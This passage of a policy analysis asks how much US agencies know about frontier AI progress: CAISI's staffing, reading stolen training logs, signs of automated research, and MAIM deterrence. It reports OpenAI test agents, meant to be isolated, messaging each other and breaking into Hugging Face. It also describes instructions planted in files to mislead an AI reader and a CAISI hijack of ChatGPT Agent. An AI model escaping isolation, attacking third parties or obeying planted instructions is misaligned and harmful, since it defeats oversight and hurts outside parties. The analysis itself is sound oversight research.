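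Most of these dates come from Anthropic or unnamed sources. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes co-founder Jack Clark as saying, "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff." Anthropic may well believe that, but it also had reason to look cooperative while the Pentagon was treating it as a security risk, and warnings about a model's power are good advertising for it.

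### Later American models

By summer, officials were using early notice to change what companies did. In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

In September OpenAI was putting its Astra model through the voluntary government review before release. Astra was the first model the company had rated "critical" for hacking ability. Altman, the chief executive, called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He had reason to speak well of it, since he was awaiting the government's verdict and the commerce secretary was interviewing him.

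Officials' longest known head start over the public since GPT-4 was several months, on the encryption research that they asked companies to pause. They learned of this research from the companies, as they had with the models.

Some briefings, however, come after a developer has begun offering the model to customers. In April OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to about 50 federal cyber specialists. It had begun offering the model to approved customers the week before, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), which reports that OpenAI also briefed allied officials.

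### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face. METR later found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They carried out more than 17,000 actions, according to The Next Web (2026).

By July 26 the break-in was in the news and Altman was preparing to brief the White House. OpenAI may have called officials earlier, or Hugging Face may have gone to the FBI, but neither company has published a date for any such contact. The government was still a week from completing its framework for testing models before release.

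Even an agency with excellent contacts at OpenAI might not have known about this break-in early. A company's staff can know about a finished model for months while they decide whom to tell, but they may not notice a break-in by agents until it is over, and the victim may find out before they do. To learn of it sooner, the government would have needed access to live monitoring at OpenAI or Hugging Face.

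### Chinese models

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 but has not said when it finished the model. The first known official assessment was CAISI's in July, when anyone could already download the model.

According to Axios, David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, said in June of that year that the American lead over China was only six to nine months. CAISI's July result of six months was at the low end of that range. But Sacks was describing China's general position and could have based his estimate on published benchmarks, so his statement does not show that officials knew about GLM-5.2.

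An analyst using only public information could have roughly predicted when a Chinese model would match GPT-5.2. In May, CAISI estimated that the best Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the American frontier. Adding eight months to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 gives August 2026. GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be equivalent to GPT-5.2, arrived in June, two months earlier than that forecast. A spy inside Zhipu could have corrected the date.

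The more worrying possibility is that Chinese companies have something better that they have not released. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that this was "quite possible" and that Americans would be foolish to assume otherwise.

Officials' statements about DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, differ. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, said in March 2025 that the White House had been watching DeepSeek since about November 2023, when the company released a model for writing code. The Cipher Brief reported that senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, although some Pentagon employees were using the company's chatbot by autumn 2024. Eight days after R1's release, Trump's press secretary said that the National Security Council was "looking into" its security implications and that the president saw it as a "wake-up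 call" for American industry, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). These accounts could all be true, since officials could follow a company for a year and still be surprised by its next model. None of the officials claimed to have known R1's abilities before DeepSeek published them.

### What insiders say they knew

Ezra Klein of The New York Times published his March 2025 interview with Buchanan under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. Klein said that people from AI companies and the government had been telling him AGI was about to arrive. Buchanan disliked the term but expected extraordinarily capable systems within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency.

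Buchanan made a forecast, though the headline suggests secret knowledge. The forecast has held up well so far, since Mythos Preview found serious flaws in nearly every major operating system a year later. That does not show that he had seen anything the public had not.

In late 2025 Buchanan explained his reasons more fully in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He said the strongest technical signal was a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably as developers use more computing power, data and parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 followed that May. The paper and GPT-3, both public, convinced Buchanan and several others who joined the White House in 2021 that computing power would determine who led in AI. The group spent 2021 and 2022 preparing limits on chip sales to China.

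The limits took effect in October 2022, when GPT-4 had already existed for two months. If Buchanan's account is right, the administration made its most important decision about AI without having seen the most important model of the time. Having people who took the published evidence seriously mattered more than early access.

Buchanan argued in Foreign Affairs in summer 2020, before joining the government, that American policy should concentrate on computing power instead of data. This written record is useful because people tend to remember having been right. He was also frank about the limits of his foresight, saying of his first interest in AI, "The truth is, I simply found it intriguing."

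Buchanan's account still has weaknesses. He helped design the chip controls and benefits if they look farsighted. By late 2025 he was also advising Anthropic and other AI companies, which he disclosed. He has never worked for an intelligence agency, so his account is better evidence of what convinced the White House than of everything the agencies had collected.

Buchanan also described AI as probably the first revolutionary technology since the railroad to come almost entirely from private companies. The government funded early work on nuclear weapons and space, so it did not need a company to volunteer the results, but it had to wait for a demonstration of GPT-4.

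Raimondo told Henshall in May 2024 that none of it had been "shocking to me", though Henshall writes that the pace of progress had startled even her. As commerce secretary, she was writing rules for the AI industry and would not want to seem surprised by it. But surprise can also be useful. The Cipher Brief article cites it in arguing for a larger intelligence office for technology, and a new administration that calls a Chinese success a wake-up call puts some of the blame on its predecessor.

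### How far the evidence goes

The episodes suggest that American developers often tell some officials about an important model before launching it. In the two launches with the best-documented dates, the company told officials weeks or months after its own staff had the model. Officials then depended on what the company chose to show them.

Two launches are too few to show how often companies give officials early notice. If companies did so only half the time, there would still be a one-in-four chance of finding it in both launches. These were also famous launches, and a company has more reason to brief a cabinet secretary about GPT-4 than about a better training method that it never plans to announce.

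The record is much thinner for OpenAI's work on reasoning models. In November 2023, Reuters reported that an internal OpenAI project called Q* had solved some mathematics problems and excited researchers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, after giving the American and British testing institutes early access. It is not publicly known whether any official knew about the project before Reuters did.

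Secrecy also biases the record. American companies like to say they warned the government, and officials like to say they were prepared. An agency that learned about a Chinese model early would normally say nothing for decades. The public record would therefore show more early knowledge of American models than of Chinese ones even if the agencies were equally well informed about both. Because sources in China are hard to recruit, it is reasonable to suspect that the agencies know less about Chinese models, but these episodes do not prove it.

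### What the companies now publish

The public now has figures on automated research that would have been valuable secrets a few years ago. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects many of them for Apollo Research, an organization that studies the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The share was over 90% on a looser standard, which counts work where AI does large parts of a task and people direct it closely.

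*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers.

OpenAI also reported that its research organization used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each human workday. Agents therefore put in 85% of the combined workdays (5.7 ÷ 6.7), but they did not necessarily do 85% of the useful work, because an agent can spend a day on a task and fail. Outsiders cannot tell from these figures which company has automated more, because there is no sound way to convert any of them into a measure comparable to Anthropic's 26%.

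Each week, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them, according to Pistillo and colleagues. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter claiming, among other things, that the companies were close to fully automating AI research, according to IFP's summary. The signers had seen more than the public, but they chose to sign and wanted the government to act, so they may not represent their colleagues.

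Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26%. The company has reasons to want a high number, which impresses investors and supports its warnings about risk, but it may also fear one because it might bring regulation. Its claim that Claude writes over 90% of the company's code is more credible because, according to an October 2026 Infobae report, Anthropic made it in a securities filing, where false statements can bring legal penalties.

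Officials with access to an American developer's records could check its figures. For example, they could draw 200 tasks at random and have outside engineers judge who had led each one. They could also apply the same test to every company. Secretly reading Anthropic's files, even if it were legal, would have given officials the August estimate only about a month before Anthropic published it. Pistillo and colleagues propose that CAISI set a common standard for what companies report, which would be cheaper than spying and would cover companies that now publish little.

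An intelligence agency could add much more on China, because no Chinese developer is known to publish comparable figures. Even a rough estimate, for example of the share of Zhipu's experiments that AI had designed, would be new to everyone outside the company.

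## Whether agencies have the expertise to understand what they collect

To estimate how much of Zhipu's research is done by AI, an agency would need the company's internal records and someone who could interpret them. Most people with that expertise work for AI developers.

### A stolen training log

Suppose the NSA copies the log of a two-month training run and a table of internal test scores from Lantern, the fictional Chinese developer. The White House wants to know whether Lantern has made a breakthrough.

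The main number in the log is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Lantern's new model is slightly worse than its last one, even though its final loss is much lower (1.80 instead of 1.95). The new model cuts text into shorter tokens, averaging 4.0 letters instead of 4.4, and shorter tokens are easier to predict. Per letter, the loss is 0.450 for the new model (1.80 ÷ 4.0) and 0.443 for the old one (1.95 ÷ 4.4).

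The log also shows the loss falling suddenly in the last week. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model toward the end of training, and the loss often drops when they do. An engineer who has managed such runs would expect this, but an analyst without that experience might report the drop as evidence of a technical discovery.

Analysts can easily get the size of the run wrong too. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. With a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, above the threshold in President Biden's reporting rule. But Lantern's model, like many Chinese ones, uses only some of its parameters, 40 billion, for each token. The correct figure is 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, 25 times smaller.

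To recognize a real advance, the analyst has to know what Lantern's old methods would have achieved with the same computing power. Developers predict this by training small models first and extending the trend. If the new run reached the predicted loss with a third of the computing power, Lantern has found something important. The analyst therefore needs the logs of the small runs, which a hacker in a hurry might leave behind because they look unimportant.

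Test scores can also mislead. Lantern's model went from 62 to 91 on a mathematics test, perhaps because the answers had got into its training data. The best check is to give the model new problems of the same difficulty, but the NSA has only the scores. It could look for scores on a test written after Lantern collected its training data, and see whether the model improved on that one as well.

Lantern may also have changed what it counts as solving a problem. A model that solves a problem in 30% of attempts has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁸). A table of scores shows neither the counting method nor the model's reasoning, and IFP adds that testers have to read hundreds of pages of that reasoning to see whether the model solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed.

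| What the analyst must judge | Who can judge it |
|---|---|
| Whether a test is contaminated or a score reflects repeated attempts | Developers, government testers, universities, independent testers |
| How much computing power the run took | The same groups |
| Whether a sudden fall in the loss is routine in a run this large | Mainly developers |
| Whether the run beat what older methods would have achieved | Mainly developers |
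| How much further training would improve the model | Mainly developers |
| Whether the files are genuine | Mainly intelligence agencies |

### Staff, money and pay

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) calls CAISI "the government's densest concentration of AI talent". CAISI had 20 to 30 full-time employees in March 2026. The British budget in the table comes from *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

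| | CAISI in 2026 | CAISI as IFP proposes | UK AI Security Institute in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $15 million | $84 million | $88 million |
| Staff | 20–30 | 184 | About 100 |

CAISI's $15 million includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Its regular funding is only $10 million.

Most of IFP's $84 million would go to staff. At about $350,000 each, including benefits and support costs, 184 employees would cost $64 million. IFP adds 10% for other overhead, then another 10% for outside contracts and 8%, or less than $6 million, for computing power. With that computing budget, even the enlarged office could test models but not train one near the frontier, and engineers learn to read a log like Lantern's by training such models.

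IFP also priced a $26 million version, which could run basic tests but would have little capacity to advise intelligence agencies on what to collect. The administration has asked Congress for about that much. Its request for the 2027 fiscal year would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). In January, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June, a House committee advanced a bill to give the office a permanent basis in law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

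A larger budget would not close the pay gap, because most federal salaries are capped at $195,200. Mahmood puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000. The best-paid job in NIST's 2025 budget for AI evaluations, which covered CAISI's predecessor, paid $164,000. That November, OpenAI offered $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for a job on its own evaluation team. Egan and colleagues point out that testing advanced models takes the same skills as training them, for which companies pay even more. Government recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

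According to NIST, CAISI employs only American citizens and requires them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The San Francisco office at least lets it recruit engineers who don't want to move.

Specialists hired for intelligence work must also wait for a security clearance. In early 2025, a top-secret clearance took roughly eight months on average. Chinese developers have recently taken about that long to match a new American model, so a specialist's knowledge could be a generation old by the time the agency could use it.

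### Departures and audits

In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that the Trump administration planned to cut about 1,200 jobs at the CIA over several years and thousands more at the NSA and other agencies. Earlier that year, the government had dismissed many probationary employees, most of them less than two years into their jobs. Recent hires were probably the most likely to know modern AI, since the Biden administration had been recruiting specialists until it left office. Nobody has published how many AI experts the intelligence agencies lost.

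CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His successor resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was still serving as acting director.

Audits have dealt mainly with agencies' own use of AI. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Defense Department had not defined or identified its AI workforce, so the department could not say how many AI specialists it had. Mahmood cites later GAO work in which agencies listed a lack of expertise in AI and in buying commercial software among their most pressing obstacles to adopting AI. Neither GAO nor an inspector general is known to have published an audit of how well the agencies understand foreign AI developers.

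### Borrowing experts

In NSPM-11, the White House gave the government's personnel office until October 3, 2026, to start setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the reserve's members as "top non-governmental experts". NSPM-11 does not say how they would get clearances or what would happen if their employers had an interest in the work.

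Under Mahmood's similar but more detailed proposal, reservists would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. That would solve the pay problem, but like the contractors IFP wants, reservists could take a competitor's methods back to their employers. An agency could reduce this risk by asking them questions without showing them the files. For example, it might ask an engineer what usually makes the loss fall in the last week of training. But an engineer who cannot see the log could miss something odd elsewhere in it that the analyst did not know to ask about.

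Secondments raise the same problem. Since 2017 the Pentagon has been able to borrow staff from companies for limited periods, and their employers keep paying them. The law bars these employees from seeing nonpublic information that has commercial value to their employer. This protection is sensible, but it would seem to rule out showing an OpenAI employee a Chinese competitor's training log, which is where the employee could help most. Academics are a safer choice, though few have trained a very large model.

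The government can also hire people for a year or two. The U.S. Tech Force, announced in December 2025, is meant to recruit technical fellows in groups of 1,000 and drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Fellows hoping to join a developer afterward may be reluctant to offend it. A waiting period before they could work for a company they had dealt with would help, but it would put off some applicants.

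Private testers under contract may also depend on the developers for business. Egan and colleagues suggest using federally funded research centers, the same kind that could check the NSA's tests. The Commerce Department already has one for cybersecurity, run by the nonprofit MITRE Corporation. Even these centers could not do all the work, because the government has to limit how much classified material leaves its offices.

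### Officials inside the companies

IFP wants CAISI staff to work inside developers' offices, where they could learn about major research projects, the use of internal models and how seriously managers take risk. An official who spent a year there would see many ordinary training runs and might then recognize an unusual one in a foreign training log.

CAISI could hardly place officials at AI companies now. Two at each of five companies would take 10 employees, or between a third and a half of its staff. The officials might also grow too friendly with the companies, which could offer them jobs at twice the salary.

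The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long faced a similar problem with the inspectors it keeps at every nuclear power plant. It normally posts at least two to each site and reassigns them within seven years. CAISI could copy both rules, probably with much shorter postings. But a nuclear plant cannot turn its inspectors away, whereas an AI developer could refuse CAISI's staff or keep them out of the most important meetings.

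Companies would also worry about what the officials passed on. CAISI could promise not to give a company's training methods to other companies or to the NSA, except in an emergency. The developers would have to trust the White House to respect that promise.

### AI tools for analysts

An AI model could compare thousands of training logs overnight and point out the unusual ones. It could also translate engineers' notes and explain what each column in a table means, which would help an agency that has only a few specialists.

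Stolen files can contain instructions meant to mislead an AI that reads them. Mahmood describes how attackers hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in ordinary documents. Lantern could plant a line in its logs instructing any AI that reads them to call the run a failure. The NSA could keep the model that reads the files on an isolated network, which would stop it from leaking anything but not from being fooled. The agency could also have a second model check the first one's work and ask people to read a sample of the files.

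Classified computing power is also scarce. In 2025 the military command for the Middle East bought 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and its chief data officer said no one else in the Defense Department seemed to have as much on classified networks. If the NSA stole Lantern's new model along with the log, those 28 chips could hold about two copies of it. Commercial data centers had tens of thousands of the same chips, but an agency could not safely run a stolen model in most of them.

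### What the agencies know better

The agencies have expertise that developers lack. The NSA is often described as the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and its specialists have sometimes been years ahead of published research. In the 1970s, the NSA and IBM knew of a code-breaking technique that academics did not publish until about 1990. The agency is probably better able than any AI company to judge the companies' recent research on breaking encryption.

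The NSA knows more than AI developers do about hacking real targets. A developer can measure whether its model takes over a simulated network, but the NSA knows how foreign networks with strong defenses respond to an intruder. IFP wants the agency to share with CAISI what it has learned from using AI in its own operations.

The national laboratories have a similar advantage with weapons. Egan and colleagues argue that only people with government expertise and classified data can thoroughly assess whether a model would help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. In 2025 Anthropic and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency said they had built a filter that separated dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. Anthropic could not have written all the test questions alone, because its staff are not supposed to know which details are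 secret.

Intelligence officers also know more than engineers do about the people who produced a file. An OpenAI engineer could explain the fall in Lantern's loss but might not notice that the log came from a server the Ministry of State Security uses to mislead foreign spies. An intelligence analyst working with an engineer who had recently trained a large model would interpret the log best.

This is a good case for the agencies' value, though most of it concerns what a model could do to the world. Skill in breaking codes may help a mathematician learn about AI training quickly, but it does not replace experience with many failed training runs.

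### What government testers have found

Government testers have found flaws that developers missed, mainly in security and safeguards. In 2025 CAISI discovered two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other defenses made the weaknesses useless to an attacker. CAISI's testers then combined the weaknesses with a trick for hijacking the AI, and about half of their attempts succeeded. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

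British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said that the two institutes had also found ways around its defenses, and that one of these findings led it to redesign part of those defenses. No government tester is publicly known to have discovered a training advance that the developer had overlooked, or to have shown that a company had automated more of its research than it realized.

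FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls CAISI's work consistently rigorous but says the office lacks the resources to evaluate the most advanced AI independently. CAISI also lacks influence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the government forced the model offline in June 2026, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision. Transformer describes a struggle among officials and business leaders whom the president listened to.

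The White House has since taken a larger role in running the office. Reuters reported in October that, six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director to help manage it. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might now alter or play down the office's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the testers more attention and perhaps more money.

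## Whether an agency could tell that a rival had automated its research

Even an agency with many AI experts would find it hard to detect automated research from outside. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test from seismic waves and a new missile from its test flights, but a developer can hand its research over to AI without new buildings or chips, because the AI agents run on computers it already has.

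*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's existing chips could do the work of about 20 million human researchers. (Alan Chan, of the research group GovAI, is not the Brookings researcher who testified to Congress in April.) OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model produces roughly 500,000 in doing a research task that would take a person one day. The estimate assumes AI that is as good as human experts and costs no more to run than current models, and the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Even at the bottom of that range, a company that gave research a tenth of this capacity would have the equivalent of 200,000 researchers, while the leading developers employ thousands. If the chips were already busy with other work, switching them to research would hardly change the company's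 electricity use.

The handover would probably also be gradual, as American companies' published figures on automation suggest. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that the last step of the handover could have the largest effect but barely show in the data. If people do a tenth of the work on a project and AI does the rest almost instantly, the project can go at most ten times as fast as when people did everything. If AI then takes over half of the remaining human work, the limit doubles to 20 times, but an analyst tracking AI's share would see it rise only from 90% to 95%.

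### Signs to watch for

In indications and warning work, analysts choose in advance which signs to watch for. Chan, Padarath and their coauthors propose 14 measures related to automation, most of which only the company could collect. The table lists four that an agency might be able to collect and adds three possible signs: faster turnover of internal models, tighter secrecy and sudden official attention. Those three signs and the table's middle column are inferences.

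| Sign | Collection that could reach it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents inside the company use more computing power, relative to customers | Intercepted scheduler records, or a source who manages the chips | Sales have slowed, or serving customers has become more efficient |
| Fewer human researchers for each result | Open sources such as staff profiles and lists of authors; human sources | Layoffs, or a decision to publish less |
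| New internal models every few weeks instead of every few months | Intercepts and human sources; tests of released models, but later | The company is updating one model, not training new ones |
| Computing power takes a larger share of research spending | Published accounts, if the company is listed; otherwise intercepts | Larger training runs or more expensive chips |
| The company needs less computing power to reach the same test score | Stolen training logs; technical reports, but later | Better data, or methods copied from others |
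| Tighter secrecy | Human sources; papers and staff posts that stop appearing | A leak, a suspected spy or new export rules |
| Sudden official attention | Intercepted messages between officials; state media | Politics, a stock market listing or an accident |

The way a company divides its computing power between its customers and its own agents comes closest to a direct measurement of automation. A growing company would use more for both, so comparing the two helps to rule out growth as the explanation. The analyst would still need to know whether the agents had designed the experiments. At Lantern, the fictional Chinese developer, agents launched 70% of the experiments but devised only 5%.

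Counting a rival's researchers is relatively easy but could mislead an analyst. Until AI can do every task, the tasks left for people become more valuable, so a company close to full automation might still be hiring. Increased research spending is also an ambiguous sign of automation. Zhipu's research budget grew 26-fold in two years, partly because it bought more computing power, but it could have needed that power for larger training runs without having automated any research.

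Many of these signs would appear only after a company had automated its research. Chan and colleagues point out that developers could also understate their automation for fear that their government would intervene, and a Chinese developer that misled its own ministry could mislead an American agency reading the ministry's files.

### What one sighting is worth

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that Lantern has automated its research at 5%, then learns that the share of Lantern's computing power used by its own agents has doubled in three months. Suppose also that such a doubling would happen at 60% of companies that had automated their research and at 15% of those that had not.

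In 1,000 such cases, 50 companies would have automated their research and 30 of them would show the sign. Of the other 950, about 143 would show it too. The chance that Lantern is one of the 30 is therefore about 17%:

(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 0.17

A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the chance that Lantern had automated its research to about 46%, still less than half. If the analyst looked for the first sign and did not find it, the chance would fall only from 5% to about 2%.

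Signs that share a cause add much less. In 2026 Beijing tightened travel rules for leading AI staff and called in several companies to discuss limits on foreign access to their models. A developer subject to such a campaign would show both tighter secrecy and more official attention, however it did its research. If the analyst has already seen the secrecy, the chance that the company has automated its research has risen to 17%. If the campaign makes official attention 50% likely at an ordinary company and 70% likely at an automated one, seeing that attention as well raises the chance to about 23%, not 46%.

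All of these percentages are invented, and the 60% would be the hardest to estimate because no company is known to have fully automated its research. An agency could estimate the 15% by checking how often the sign had appeared at ordinary companies. It would need to make this estimate carefully, because if the true figure were 30%, it would take two independent signs to reach 17%.

An agency that watches several companies will also have more false alarms. If it watches six companies and none has automated its research, there is a 62% chance that at least one will show a given sign (1 − 0.85⁶). Requiring two independent signs at the same company cuts this to about 13%, but the agency would then miss 64% of real cases (1 − 0.6²).

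How much certainty the agency needs depends on what it would do next. A 17% chance easily justifies asking for more intercepts or telling the president. But sabotage at 17%, even if it always worked, would make sense only if missing a real case were nearly five times as harmful as attacking by mistake (0.83 ÷ 0.17). At 46%, a miss would have to be only about 1.2 times as harmful. If sabotage worked half the time, both ratios would double. A mistaken attack could start a war and a miss could leave a rival dominant, and nobody knows how to quantify either harm.

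### A proposal that depends on the answer

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to be ready for that kind of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that if a rival tried to dominate the world with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, states would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that the prospect of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

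Under MAIM, a state could begin with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centers. The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research entirely on its own instead of helping people do it. A state would therefore have to detect a change that leaves few outward signs, and be confident enough about it to attack another country.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are visible, but a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm, as DeepSeek's R1 partly did. The United States might see China buying chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing. Arnold also thinks a breakthrough could come too fast for spies to report, and that the work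 could be spread across too many laboratories for them to watch. Spying could raise tensions, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the method too.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare this with nuclear deterrence, where a state can see missiles coming and knows that it must respond. AI progress has no such moment, because a developer can automate a little more each month, and no single month's change would seem to justify an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI development, also points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that Hendrycks and his coauthors' argument is circular. They expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state could not make the threat convincing if it needed those inspections to know when to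 carry it out.

### The replies

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the proposal's critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. States would be tempted to strike early anyway, so it is better to agree on warnings, limited first steps and verification methods. They add that deterrence does not need an exact trigger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat.

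This is a fair answer to the claim that MAIM creates the problem, but it does not help an analyst decide whether Lantern has crossed the line. The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it seems, because the victim of a cyberattack on the power grid would notice the blackout, whereas a rival's recursion might run for months before anyone outside noticed.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, automated AI research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. That depends on when the agency notices the automation. In one model by Chan and colleagues, software first doubles in quality 4.5 months after full automation, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. AI progress reaches only about four times today's speed after 14 months, but passes ten times today's speed after about 17. An agency that noticed the change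 at 14 months would therefore have about three months before progress passed ten times today's speed. The model uses limited data and assumes that no bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, slows the work.

Better security at the developers could also undermine MAIM. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, explain that security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and disrupt it. The American government is trying to make its developers much harder to penetrate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, but a company protecting its secrets from thieves may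 not be able to leave them visible to foreign analysts.

MIRI would move the trigger for state action to something an agency can see long before anyone has automated research, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. This would make detection much easier, but the world would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and a state might have to threaten war over a data center that its rival said was running a hospital's cloud service.

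### What two 2026 papers ask governments to track

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, are among the coauthors of Chan and Winter's paper, as are Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They warn that substantial automation could happen without anyone outside the company seeing it, and ask governments to consider requiring reports on three subjects:

- whether an explosion is likely, which depends on how far shortages of computing power or data, slow training runs and tasks that only people can do are holding research back;
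- whether one has begun, judged by the share of research contributions that come from AI and by how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient;
- whether people still have control, including who decides to give AI more of the work and what has gone wrong so far.

Governments could require these reports only from companies under their jurisdiction. For rival states, Chan and colleagues suggest international norms for reporting early-warning signs, and they want states to make clear whether and how they would deter each other. China's reporting would be voluntary, and a state that was ahead would have the least reason to report.

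*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists things governments must know to keep the option of restraining AI later, including existing stocks of chips, new chip production, AI capabilities at home, progress toward automated research, and rivals' progress. Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited the best of them into a secret program might find it hard to hide their disappearance from foreign spies. AI that could do the research would remove this clue, because the program would need far fewer researchers.

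Barnett concludes that no reliable sign will appear before the point of no return, and that governments should therefore act early. This makes sense if early action is cheap, as tracking chips would be. The argument is weaker for expensive restrictions, because someone could have made it at any time in the past few years and could make it again next year.

### Monitoring computing power without permission

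To track foreign computing power on their own, as IFP wants, American agencies would use intercepts, human sources, satellite photographs, infrared sensors, and records of the chip supply chain.

Meters that use power consumption to infer what kind of work chips are doing would mainly support agreements. If the United States and China agreed to limit automated research, each could let the other install these meters. But the meters would be useless if either side had a large undeclared data center. They may also not be ready when governments want a deal. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on such technology.

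Such monitoring would be good at finding large sites. Suppose analysts estimate from infrared images and power lines that a building uses 100 megawatts. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the building could hold about 71,000 chips, enough to train a leading model. Analysts could not be sure of the number without knowing the type of chip, but they could tell that the site existed and roughly how large a project it could support.

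Supply records are a weaker way to find what the satellites miss. If an agency believes that China has a million advanced chips and has located 950,000, the other 50,000 might be in a secret cluster. But if its estimate of the total could be 10% too high, those chips may not exist. A hidden project could use fewer chips than the estimate's margin of error, so supply records might not reveal it even if the agency had located nearly every chip.

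Better algorithms would make automated research easier to hide. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training took equally long, a model that takes 50,000 chips to train today would need about 5,600 in two years at the slow rate and 14 at the fast rate. A finished model can already run on a few chips, but a large automated research program would need many more for its thousands of agents and their experiments.

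Monitoring from outside could not establish whether people or AI are doing the research. A data center gives off the same heat whether people or AI designed the experiments its chips are running. Customers may use a chatbot less at night, so a site that runs at full power around the clock is perhaps doing something other than serving customers, but that could be an ordinary training run.

An agreement to switch off particular data centers would be the easiest to check, since idle chips give off little heat. If an agreement let the data centers run but required people to stay in charge of the research, checking it would require meters or inspectors inside the buildings, or a source at the company.
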